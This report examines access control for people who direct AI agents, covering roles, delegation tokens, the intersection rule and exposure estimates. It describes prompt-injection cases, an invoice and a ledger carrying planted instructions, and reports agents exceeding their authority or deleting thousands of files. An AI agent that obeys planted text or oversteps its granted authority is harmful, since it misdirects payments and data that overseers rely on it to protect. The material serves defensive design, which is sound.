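# Access control for people who direct AI agents: reassessing roles, limits and approvals

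## Roles, permissions and internal control before agents

Access control determines who may read, change or use what in a computer system. In most organisations, these rights depend on a person's job. A bank, for example, gives its tellers one set of rights and its loan officers another. Employees now also hand parts of their work to AI agents. An agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through other programs to reach a goal. The person who directs it, and whose authority it uses, is its operator. An agent can use an operator's rights far faster than the operator can, and one operator can run many agents at once. Organisations therefore have to work out whether the rights they chose for someone working without agents still suit that person when directing them.

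In an invented company, a payables analyst, who pays suppliers, can read 40,000 supplier records and release payments of up to $10,000 each from a queue of 5,000 approved invoices that average $2,000. Larger payments need a supervisor. A separate role permits changes to suppliers' bank details, and nobody may hold both roles, because that person could send a genuine payment to their own account. The analyst releases 60 payments by hand in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes.

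### Role-based access control

The analyst's rights come with the job. Security specialists call this role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators grant permissions to roles and assign people to those roles. Commercial systems already worked in a similar way when Ferraiolo and Kuhn of NIST, the US standards agency, formally described the practice in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). At the time, civilian organisations mostly used discretionary access control, in which a user who can open a file may let others open it too. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that the company owns the records a clerk works with, so the company should decide who gets access, and users should not be able to pass their access on. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but cannot give that right to a nurse. An analyst who lets an agent use the analyst's rights comes close to what this principle forbids,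 though in 1992 nobody had to decide whether a piece of software counted as another user.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's version has three rules. A user can run a transaction only while acting in a role, the user must be entitled to take on that role, and the transaction must be on the role's list. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn pointed out that this allows further restrictions, as when a trainee holds the supervisor's role with some of its transactions switched off. A cap on payments per hour could be added in the same way.

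Permissions are also narrower than "read" or "write". A bank teller entering a deposit and an accounting supervisor entering a correction may need identical read and write access to the same files, but they are allowed to run different procedures. Similarly, the analyst has permission to release a payment against an approved invoice, which is much narrower than permission to write to the payments file.

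The vocabulary now in general use comes largely from Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*.

| Part | Meaning | In the payables department |
|---|---|---|
| User | A human being | The analyst |
| Role | A job function, with its authority and responsibility | Payables analyst |
| Permission | Approval for one kind of access to one or more objects | Release a payment of up to $10,000 |
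| Session | A stretch of work in which one user switches on some or all of their roles | The analyst's login on Tuesday morning |
| Constraint | A rule about which arrangements of the other parts are acceptable | Nobody holds both the analyst's role and the bank-details role |

Two relations connect the parts. User assignment, UA, is a set of pairs (user, role). Permission assignment, PA, is a set of pairs (permission, role). A user may have many roles and a role many users, and the same goes for permissions. The active roles in a session s must all be roles that UA gives to the session's user, and the session then has every permission attached to any of them:

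permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

A permission is either assigned to a role in PA or it isn't, and the formula has no term for how often or how quickly a session uses a permission, or for the total sum involved. Constraints let an administrator limit how many sessions a user has open at once, but one session may still release a single payment or all 5,000. Sandhu and colleagues also placed sequences of operations outside the scope of RBAC. They gave the example of a purchase requisition, which has to pass through several steps before anyone issues a purchase order, and expected other controls on top of RBAC to govern the order of those steps.

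Roles are convenient because they are stable. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations which found that the permissions attached to roles change slowly compared with the people who hold them. Administrators add and remove members every week but seldom reconsider what the role should allow. So permissions chosen to suit analysts' needs can stay in force for years after analysts have changed how they work.

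The model also assumes that users are human. Sandhu and colleagues noted that "user" could be stretched to cover "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", but limited it to human beings for simplicity. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) did the same, and the proposal became a US industry standard in 2004, according to NIST. The 1996 paper also warns that rules for keeping roles apart fail if one person has two user identifiers, because the system treats that person as two users.

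### Least privilege and separation of duties

RBAC is a mechanism for enforcing whatever policy an administrator sets, good or bad. The principles that usually guide that policy are older than RBAC. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed design principles that security engineers still cite. One is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an error or stolen credentials.

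Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe three steps for applying the principle of least privilege. The administrator identifies the user's job, determines the minimum set of privileges it requires, and restricts the user to that set. How much access this grants depends on how broadly the administrator describes the job. The analyst's work may involve any supplier, so the role covers all 40,000 records, even though a day's 60 payments concern at most 60 suppliers. The role grants the minimum for the post, but far more than a day's work requires. While people worked by hand, closing that gap seldom seemed worth the trouble.

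Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes separation of privilege, which is easy to confuse with separation of duties. It means requiring two keys for a single lock, as with a bank safe-deposit box. This is safer than requiring one key because different people can keep the keys, so no one accident, deception or betrayal is enough to open the lock. Requiring a supervisor as well as the analyst for payments above $10,000 adds a second key of this kind. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, intended to allow human judgement about whether the access is needed. A second key helps to the extent that its holder exercises that judgement.

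Separation of duties divides a process so that no one can complete it alone. Bookkeepers practised it long before computers, and David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in 1987 with a comparison of commercial and military policies. Military systems of the period mainly guarded secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care at least as much about preventing anyone from falsifying the books. In their scheme, people change important data only through certified procedures, the system records which user may run which procedure on which data, and the organisation assigns the steps of a sensitive process to different users. Ferraiolo and colleagues later described the aim as ensuring that fraud and major errors cannot happen without deliberate collusion. They added that organisations make collusion less likely by giving the separate tasks to people with different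 skills or divergent interests.

Static separation applies when roles are assigned. Ferraiolo and colleagues define it as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles, n is at least 2, and no user may be assigned to n or more roles from the set. The payables rule is the simplest case, with rs = {payables analyst, bank-details editor} and n = 2. A looser rule might let a person hold two of the four roles in a purchasing process, but not three. The definition also covers inherited roles, so if the payments supervisor automatically receives everything the analyst has, the supervisor cannot be a bank-details editor either. An auditor can check all this from the list of assignments, without observing users' activity.

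The system enforces dynamic separation while people use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought static rules could be too rigid for commerce because they might cost more than the losses they prevented. In a small office, the same people may have to both initiate and authorise payments. A dynamic rule allows that, provided nobody authorises a payment they initiated. To enforce this rule, the system has to check the user's identity and the payment's history as well as the user's role. In 1990, Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from commercial practice that mechanisms built to the US defence criteria could not implement on their own.

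The 2001 proposal uses "dynamic" for a weaker rule, under which a user may not have conflicting roles active in the same session. On its own, this rule would let someone initiate a payment, switch roles, and then authorise the same payment. A product advertised as having dynamic separation of duties may offer either version, and a person redesigning access should find out which.

### Internal control

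Accountants treat these rules as part of internal control, the procedures by which an organisation makes its operations, reporting and compliance reliable. The most influential description of internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Five American associations of accountants, financial executives and internal auditors sponsor COSO. They founded it in 1985 to study what leads to fraudulent financial reporting, according to AGA's *COSO Components of Internal Controls*. COSO issued its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992. The current edition dates from 2013, with guidance on generative AI added in 2026.

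COSO divides internal control into five components. The control environment is the foundation and consists of standards of conduct, board oversight, clear lines of authority, and people who are accountable for their part. In risk assessment, management works out what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, including fraud. Control activities are the actions that reduce those risks, such as the analyst's $10,000 ceiling. Information and communication covers the records and messages people need to run the controls. Through monitoring, the organisation checks that all five components are in place and working, and reports problems to someone who can fix them. COSO sets out seventeen principles across the components. The ninth, which applies directly to agents, is that the organisation identifies and assesses changes that could significantly affect its system of internal control.

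The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adapts these principles for government in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. Other organisations may use it too, and it is often more specific than COSO's summary. It distinguishes preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. The ban on one person holding both payables roles is preventive, while having a colleague compare yesterday's payments with the invoices is detective. GAO wants managers to consider preventive controls first, and notes that detective controls are less effective the later the correction comes. If the company compares payments with invoices each morning, a day of errors in manual processing leaves at most 60 payments to correct.

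COSO and GAO both expect internal control to provide "reasonable assurance" rather than perfection. GAO lists common ways that controls fail, including human error, collusion, and managers overriding the rules. If an organisation is too small to separate duties, GAO tells it to design an alternative control for the same risk.

Access rights also become outdated when people change posts and keep their old permissions, or when a temporary grant outlives its purpose. GAO therefore has management regularly review whether credentials and access rights are still appropriate, and update them promptly when someone moves or leaves. In practice, a manager receives a list of who holds which role and confirms or removes each entry. In the 2001 proposal, every RBAC system must be able to show which users hold a role, but showing which permissions a role contains is optional, because many well-accepted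 products could not do it. A manager can then confirm that someone is still an analyst without seeing what an analyst can do. Even a complete list of permissions does not show how quickly they are used.

### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a request that names a tool and gives the details, such as the invoice number and amount for a payment tool. The program around the model runs the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the goal has been reached or something else stops it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress that an agent's tools determine what it can invoke, but authorisation governs what it is allowed to do.

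They also explain that an agent's permissions are hard to fix in advance because the user states a goal and the agent chooses the steps as it works. Suppose the analyst tells an agent to clear the invoices due this week. The agent might open each supplier's record when it reaches the invoice, or it might first read all 40,000 records to look for duplicates. The analyst's permissions allow both. A person would be unlikely to consider reading every record, so the company never had to decide whether an analyst should.

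Companies have long run batch programs that release thousands of payments at a time, so speed alone should not be treated as the danger. But a batch program follows steps that programmers fixed in its code, and ordinary change control requires testing and independent review of those steps before the program handles real money. An agent chooses its steps during the run, partly based on the documents it reads, so it combines a batch program's speed with something like a clerk's discretion. The Green Book of 2025 touches on this only briefly, in a footnote that tells managers who rely on AI to make or carry out decisions to control the risks in its data sources and data processing. The footnote does not mention speed.

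The analyst's role has a limit on each payment but none on the day's total. The company hardly needed a daily limit, because a dishonest or confused analyst releasing one payment every eight minutes could make only 60 wrong payments in a day, and a colleague might well notice sooner. Probably nobody wrote this reasoning down. It was implicit in the company's ordinary assessment of how much harm a role could do, which stayed low because a person can only work so fast.

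The company's agent releases 20 payments a minute, 160 times the analyst's pace. Each payment still comes from an authorised role, stays under $10,000 and settles an approved invoice, so it passes the same checks as before. The role was acceptable partly because a person could use it only slowly, and the company now has to decide which controls should replace that limit.

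## How an AI agent comes to hold a person's authority

The payables company needs new limits for an agent that releases 20 payments a minute. It can limit the agent without also limiting the analyst only if its payment system can distinguish between them, which depends on how the agent got the analyst's authority. An agent can act as the operator (impersonation), act on the operator's behalf under its own name (delegation), or act under its own name with permissions that do not depend on who is asking (a service identity).

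### Impersonation, service identities and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the usual definitions of impersonation and delegation. It extends OAuth, a framework that lets one program use another on a person's behalf. An agent that impersonates its operator has all the operator's rights within some defined context, and is "indistinguishable" from the operator there. The context can be small, since the standard allows for impersonation that expires or works only once, but it often covers everything the operator can do.

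Impersonation is popular because it is easy. A developer only has to pass the user's existing credentials to the agent, as the software company Red Hat points out in a post arguing for delegation. Giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become common, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments. Employees can also use impersonation without choosing to, when they run an agent on their own computer under their own account.

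Companies already use service accounts for software such as payroll systems and nightly batch jobs, so giving one to an agent is familiar, and it suits work that runs when nobody is signed in. The keys to these accounts tend to be long-lived and give broad access. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an invented case in which a team on a tight deadline reuses a service account with broad procurement permissions for an agent. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details. NIST says that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get a prototype running, but that anyone who obtains such a key can use it and that people leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

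With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and receives some of the operator's rights. This takes more work to set up, because the company needs a server that issues credentials containing both identities, and the target systems must check both. The table compares the three arrangements for the payables agent, including what happens if an outsider hijacks it (gains control of what its model writes).

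| | Impersonation | Service identity | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the payment system sees | The analyst | The agent | The agent, acting for the analyst |
| What its log shows | The analyst released the payment | The agent's account released the payment, with no sign of who asked | The agent released the payment for the analyst |
| What a hijacked agent can do | Anything the analyst's credentials allow | Anything the account allows, whoever started the task | Only what the analyst and the agent are both permitted to do |
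| Why organisations choose it | It works immediately with existing systems | It runs unattended and resembles existing automation | It narrows the agent's authority and keeps both names on record |

Many organisations do not know which arrangement they have. Microsoft, which sells identity software, wrote in July 2026 that teams consistently fail to say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated authority or a mixture. Investigations then stall even when the logs are complete, because nobody can tell who authorised an action. An auditor can find out which arrangement is in use by having the agent perform one harmless action and checking which names appear in the target system's log.

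### One delegated request, step by step

Suppose the analyst asks the payables agent to clear this week's invoices. The whole finance department uses this agent, so its own permissions include some that the analyst lacks:

analyst = {read invoices, read suppliers, release payments, email suppliers}

agent = {read invoices, read suppliers, release payments, change bank details}

1. The analyst signs in. The company's authorisation server issues a token, a signed record that a program presents with its requests in place of a password. This token identifies the analyst.
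2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate token.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a new one. The analyst's is the "subject token" and the agent's is the "actor token". The request can also list the target system and the permissions the agent wants. The analyst's token may contain a "may act" entry identifying who is allowed to represent the analyst, which the server can check.
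4. The server issues a short-lived token that identifies both the analyst and the agent.
5. The agent presents the new token to the finance system, which applies the intersection rule. Under this rule, a delegated agent may do only what both the operator and the agent are permitted to do:

   effective permissions = analyst ∩ agent = {read invoices, read suppliers, release payments}

6. The agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, which compares invoices with purchase orders. It needs only to read invoices, so the server exchanges the agent's token for a narrower one.

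The agent cannot email suppliers, because its own permissions do not include that, and it cannot change bank details for this analyst, because the analyst may not. The two tokens might look like this:

| Field | Payables agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Analyst | Analyst |
| Current actor ("act") | Payables agent | Invoice checker |
| Earlier actor (a second "act" inside the first) | None | Payables agent |
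| Permissions ("scope") | Read invoices, read suppliers, release payments | Read invoices |
| Target ("aud") | Finance system | Finance system |
| Lifetime | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

If a program requests several permissions at several systems at once, the request covers all of those permissions at each system. Using a separate token for each system avoids this.

Red Hat demonstrated the intersection rule with five documents. A user called Bob belongs to the finance and administration departments and can open three of the documents. He delegates to a summarising agent whose own permissions cover finance and engineering. Bob and the agent have only finance in common, so Bob can open two documents through the agent, one of which is public. Another agent has access to every department, but it cannot show Bob a human-resources document. The system refuses any request from an agent that is not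 acting for a user.

RFC 8693 does not contain the intersection rule, so the organisation has to write it into the authorisation server's policy, which determines what goes into a token. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can only produce impersonation. Even when the request includes an actor token, the server may issue a token that identifies only the analyst. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise support for RFC 8693 while its product impersonates users. A buyer should ask to see a token that the product has issued.

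Chains of agents create further problems. Jones and colleagues require the target system to decide based only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. The finance system would therefore ignore the payables agent's permissions when the invoice checker calls, so the server has to narrow the scope before it issues the second token. Red Hat's system instead allows only the permissions that every party in the chain has. Its sample tokens also put the agent in the subject field and the user in the actor field, which reverses the standard's order, so a system that followed the standard would read them as Alice acting on behalf of the agent.

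*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and checking actor chains, because RFC 8693 has none. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. Both are drafts by individuals, and there are competing proposals. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, December 2026) provides a guide to the proposals, two of which are unrelated but share the name AAuth. Organisations that set up delegation now should expect to change token formats later.

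### Confused deputies and prompt injection

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write to the directory where a company kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program holds authority from one party, takes instructions from another, and uses the authority for a purpose the first party never intended.

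Agents are especially prone to this because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Suppose the analyst is holding back several approved invoices because of a dispute with the supplier. The supplier then sends another invoice with a small-print instruction for any automated system to release all outstanding payments. If the agent obeys, the intersection rule still protects the bank details, but it cannot stop the payments, because each one passes the usual checks and the agent has permission to release it for this analyst.

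Shared agents create the opposite danger, that a person can gain access nobody granted them. Suppose the payables agent runs under a service identity that can read every supplier's bank details, and an intern who may only read invoices asks it for a supplier's account number. The finance system checks only the agent's permissions, so it returns the number, and the intern may not realise they have exceeded their own access. With delegation, the finance system would also check the intern's permissions and reject the request.

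That solution works for a single request but not for what the agent remembers between requests. *The Agent Access Model*, by Matt Silverlock of Cloudflare, a network and security company, describes an agent that serves a team in which Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and Bob then asks about the discussion. If the agent draws on Alice's material, it leaks the figures, but if it uses only sources that both can read, it becomes less useful to the team. Reusing a stored answer is also unsafe, because the permission check was for Alice, not Bob.

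Silverlock suggests labelling each item in the agent's memory with the authority under which the agent obtained it, and checking the labels against the rights of whoever is asking. But the labels would have to survive when the model combines sources into new text, and Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does this from end to end. Until one exists, an organisation can give each user a separate copy of the agent's memory, or restrict a shared agent to what all its users may see.

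### What "Delegation Without Trust" tested

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and look at how much harm the agent can still do. They set five security goals:

- A hijacked agent cannot use more authority than someone explicitly delegated to it.
- Each further delegation can only narrow that authority.
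- A stolen credential does not work outside the program that received it.
- The organisation can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority.
- Investigators can trace every privileged action to a chain of delegation.

They derive eight requirements from these goals. The most important is that software outside the model must decide whether to allow each action, because an attacker who controls the model also controls its decisions.

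The first test system, modelled on what its builders regard as common practice, passed one broad credential unchanged from agent to sub-agent and let the model decide which actions to allow. It failed against all four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. These failures were inevitable because the system met none of the eight requirements.

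Their examination of real software is more informative. They ran LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of two similar toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the requirements by default, so a developer who wants to confine an agent has to build the controls separately. They also read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met five others, but it had no way to make each delegation narrower than the last.

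The paper supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest, because it covers developer toolkits and published standards but leaves out the commercial identity products that a large company would probably use alongside them. Dantuluri and Sundi also found that none of nine standards and building blocks met all eight of their requirements, but they relied on their own reading of the specifications. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product of the kind they recommend.

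One proposed safeguard is a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower token at each delegation, ties that token to the program receiving it, and checks every tool call. Researchers tested it in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when it held a broad credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

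Both figures follow from the experiment's design, since 8,100 was the size of the environment and 1.5 was the average size of the sub-agent's task. The useful result is that adding company systems can expand what a sub-agent with a broad credential can reach, but not what one with a narrowed token can reach. A check took about 2.6 microseconds, negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity.

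The experiment did not use a live model, and the authors have not yet built the broker into the toolkits they examined. They report that the broker blocked the confused deputy, but it checks whether an agent has authority for an action, not what the action is for. It would stop the payables agent from changing bank details but would allow the payments to the disputed supplier, unless someone had written a condition into the token to exclude those payments.

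Standards help only if developers implement them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey in which H. Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach tools. More than 40% offered their tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Two vendors' designs

Cloudflare and Microsoft sell products that could implement the controls they recommend, so their guidance is also marketing. It is still a useful description of how the parts of a full system might work together.

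Silverlock's model applies the intersection rule to a single task. Someone writes a template in advance that lists what a type of task may do. When a task starts, the system grants only the permissions shared by the template, the person who started the task and the agent, then applies any restrictions the data's owners have set. Nobody can expand the resulting permissions during the task. The agent's credential expires no later than the task does, and works only with a secret key that the AI model never receives.

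Two separate layers then enforce the ceiling: the harness, which is the program that carries out the model's tool calls, and the network, which blocks connections the task doesn't need. Neither layer relies on instructions in the prompt, because injected text can override them.

The most unusual component, which Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet, removes permissions once an agent has handled sensitive data. In the paper's example, an agent reconciles a company's ledgers each night. It may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a summary to the finance team. Because the report is sensitive, the harness withholds it from the model until the system has cut off both routes to the processor. One of the ledgers contains injected text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do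 so, and the harness blocks the attempt.

The summary also contains only status codes and totals in a fixed format, which leaves little room to hide stolen data. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak to an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, or through a route that neither layer covers. The paper describes a design and gives no test results.

Microsoft recommends that each agent have its own identity, a written purpose and a named owner who answers for approvals and incidents. The agent's roles should match particular tasks rather than a department. Every system it calls should check the agent's permissions again instead of relying on an earlier check. Logs should record the agent, the role it used, the resource, the action, the time and the person it acted for, plus an identifier that links the same piece of work across systems. Microsoft also warns about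 teams that give an agent read-only access at first, grant it broad write access when they later want it to fix the problems it finds, and never revisit that decision.

### NIST's questions

NIST has yet to publish a practice guide for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions. It asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It also asks how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation in a log that nobody can alter, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

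When an agent combines data from several sources, the intersection rule cannot determine how sensitive the combined data is or whether the user may see it. A user might be entitled to read each source separately but not the conclusion the agent draws from all of them. The project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November conference talk. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series that began in August, appeared in October. In November, NCCoE's project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarized the comments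 and invited further feedback. The page now uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", so a search for the older term may miss newer material.

### What the intersection rule leaves open

The intersection rule removes only permissions that the operator or the agent lacks. If the company gives the agent every permission the analyst has, the rule removes nothing. Its value therefore depends on how carefully the company chooses the agent's own permissions.

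The rule also gives the same result however many requests the agent makes. If the agent works through all 5,000 approved invoices, the finance system computes the intersection 5,000 times, and it includes "release payments" every time. Like a role, the intersection limits the kinds of action an agent may take, but not the number, speed or total value of those actions.

It also does not cover combinations. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent link information and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. The Trust Ratchet can block a dangerous sequence if someone has identified it in advance and written a rule for it. If the company later lets the payables agent email suppliers without such a rule, the agent could read one supplier's prices and send them to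 a competitor, and both steps would pass the intersection check.

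## Estimating how far an agent extends a person's reach

Under the intersection rule, the payables agent can release payments for the analyst but cannot change bank details. The company still does not know how many payments could go wrong before someone intervenes. To find out, it needs to estimate reach and exposure. Reach is everything a person can read or change in a given time, directly or through agents. Exposure is the loss possible before someone stops a wrong course of action. Both can grow greatly while the analyst's permissions stay the same.

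### What changes when a person directs an agent

The payables agent releases a payment every three seconds, while the analyst takes eight minutes. Other actions can be even faster. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. An auditor should therefore measure the pace of each kind of action separately.

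An operator can also run several agents at once. Ten copies of the payables agent would release 200 payments a minute and finish the queue of 5,000 approved invoices in 25 minutes. Each agent gets less of the operator's attention as the number grows.

Agents may use permissions that the operator has never used. Suppose the analyst's role includes a function that exports supplier records to a spreadsheet. The analyst has never needed it and may not know it exists. If the function is among the agent's tools, the agent may well choose it as the quickest way to look for duplicate invoices.

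The operator also loses the pauses in which people notice mistakes. An analyst who is paying the wrong suppliers may realise on the third payment that something is off, but the agent reaches its third payment within nine seconds. It takes no breaks, and no colleague is there to ask why the same supplier has come up twice. The agent can check invoices too, perhaps more carefully than a tired clerk, but if it has misunderstood the task, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding in every check.

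These changes need different remedies. A cap on payments per hour limits speed, and if it covers all the analyst's agents together, it also limits the effect of running several. It doesn't restrict the export function, but the company can remove that permission. Neither measure restores the analyst's chance to notice a mistake.

### An illustrative formula for exposure

A rough formula can combine these changes. It is an illustration, useful for comparing one arrangement with another, and nobody should read its results as forecasts:

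exposure = value per action × min(items reachable, actions per hour × hours to stop) × share that cannot be recovered

The formula uses "min", the smaller of the two quantities in brackets, because an agent can't pay more invoices than the queue contains, however long it runs.

| Term | Meaning | How an agent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Value per action | What one wrong action could cost | Rises if the agent uses a more powerful permission than the person did |
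| Items reachable | How many records, payments or files the permissions cover | Rises in practice if the agent uses access the person left alone |
| Actions per hour | The combined pace of the person and all their agents | Rises with speed and with the number of agents |
| Hours to stop | Time from the first wrong action until no further one can take effect | Rises if nobody pauses to look |
| Share that cannot be recovered | The part of the loss that remains after repair | Depends mainly on backups, banks and other parties |

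Suppose the payables department starts paying invoices it should have held, and nobody stops it for four hours. The average invoice is $2,000, and the company recovers none of the money. The analyst, working by hand, releases 7.5 payments an hour, so the mistake covers 30 payments and costs $60,000. The agent releases 1,200 an hour, so the mistake covers 4,800 payments and costs $9.6 million.

| Who releases the payments | Time to stop | Wrong payments | Exposure |
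|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst by hand | 4 hours | 30 | $60,000 |
| One agent | 4 hours | 4,800 | $9.6 million |
| One agent | 5 minutes | 100 | $200,000 |
| One agent | 90 seconds | 30 | $60,000 |
| Ten agents | 4 hours | 5,000 (the whole queue) | $10 million |
| Ten agents | 5 minutes | 1,000 | $2 million |

To match the manual figure, the company would have to stop the agent within 90 seconds, including the time needed to notice the problem, decide to act, and block payments already in progress. Someone watching the screen might manage it. The colleague who compares payments with invoices the next morning would be too late, because the agent empties the queue in four hours and ten minutes.

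The number of agents matters most to a company that can stop them quickly. If stopping them takes four hours, a single agent has nearly finished the queue by then, so nine more add only 4% to the exposure. If it takes five minutes, nine more agents multiply the exposure by ten. A company that has shortened its time to stop can therefore lose most of the benefit by letting each analyst start as many agents as they like.

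The average is also accurate only if the wrong payments are typical. An attacker who hijacked the agent would presumably start with the largest invoices. Each payment can be up to $10,000, so 100 payments in five minutes could cost as much as $1 million instead of $200,000. But an honest mistake might affect only one invoice in fifty, and genuine suppliers often return money they should not have received. If they returned three-quarters of it, the four-hour figure would fall from $9.6 million to $2.4 million.

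The formula leaves out how likely a mistake is. When stopping takes four hours, the agent's exposure is 160 times the analyst's, so such mistakes would have to be 160 times rarer with the agent for the average loss to stay the same. They may be that rare for some tasks, but a company that relies on this needs its own record of the agent's errors. A small company may also not survive one $9.6 million loss, even if the average looks acceptable.

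### How much access people leave unused

An agent's reach depends partly on how much access its operator has never used. Oso, which sells authorisation software, and Cyera, which sells data security, tried to measure this in a joint study in March 2026. Oso's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of their permissions and accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

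Permission usage measures whether someone has used a permission, while resource access measures how many individual records they have opened. An analyst who opens one supplier record therefore scores 100% on permission usage for reading supplier records. The analyst makes about 3,840 payments in 90 days, or roughly 64 working days. Even if every payment went to a different supplier, the analyst would open fewer than 10% of the 40,000 records. An organisation that checks only permission usage would conclude that the analyst's access fits the job.

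Much of the unused access seems to belong to people who never open the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications, and the active ones use 17% of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, overall usage would be below 1% (17% of 4%), not the 4% implied by the title. Active workers may hold more permissions than others, or the averages may cover different sets of applications. Either way, closing unused accounts may remove a lot of access before anyone has to redesign a role.

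A 90-day study can also miss some work. A permission that an accountant uses only at year-end would count as unused in a study that ran from March to May. Organisations should check for seasonal and emergency tasks before removing access based on figures like these.

The sample was not random. Oso acknowledges that it comes from companies that already invest in tools to manage access and data, so companies without such tools may have even more unused access. Oso and Cyera also benefit if readers find the results alarming, and Oso's report ends with an invitation to book a meeting.

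The study did not measure what agents do with unused permissions. Oso compares a human team that reads 9% of its records in 90 days with an agent that reads 100% in seconds, and labels the comparison "illustrative". An agent would extend its operator's reach this far only if it held all of the operator's permissions and something led it to use them, such as a broad instruction, an error or an attacker. An agent with a narrow task and its own identity meets neither condition.

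Oso says that most companies let agents inherit human permissions by default, but a survey by Syskit, another security vendor, suggests a much lower figure. Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees, and only 9% said that an agent inherits the full permissions of whoever deployed it (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). Respondents may not have known what their agents inherit, though. While 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access.

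### Effort as an unwritten control

When people worked by hand, they left most of their access unused because using it took effort. The legal paper *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) describes this kind of protection as a latent structural constraint, which arises when the state of technology happens to make some conduct too difficult to carry out widely. It distinguishes latent constraints from explicit ones, such as a fence built to keep people out.

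Surden gives the example of paper court records, which were open to the public and often contained social security numbers and financial details. Collecting those details meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading through thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so there was little pressure to prohibit it. When courts put searchable records online, the protection this effort had provided disappeared, although no legislature had voted to remove it.

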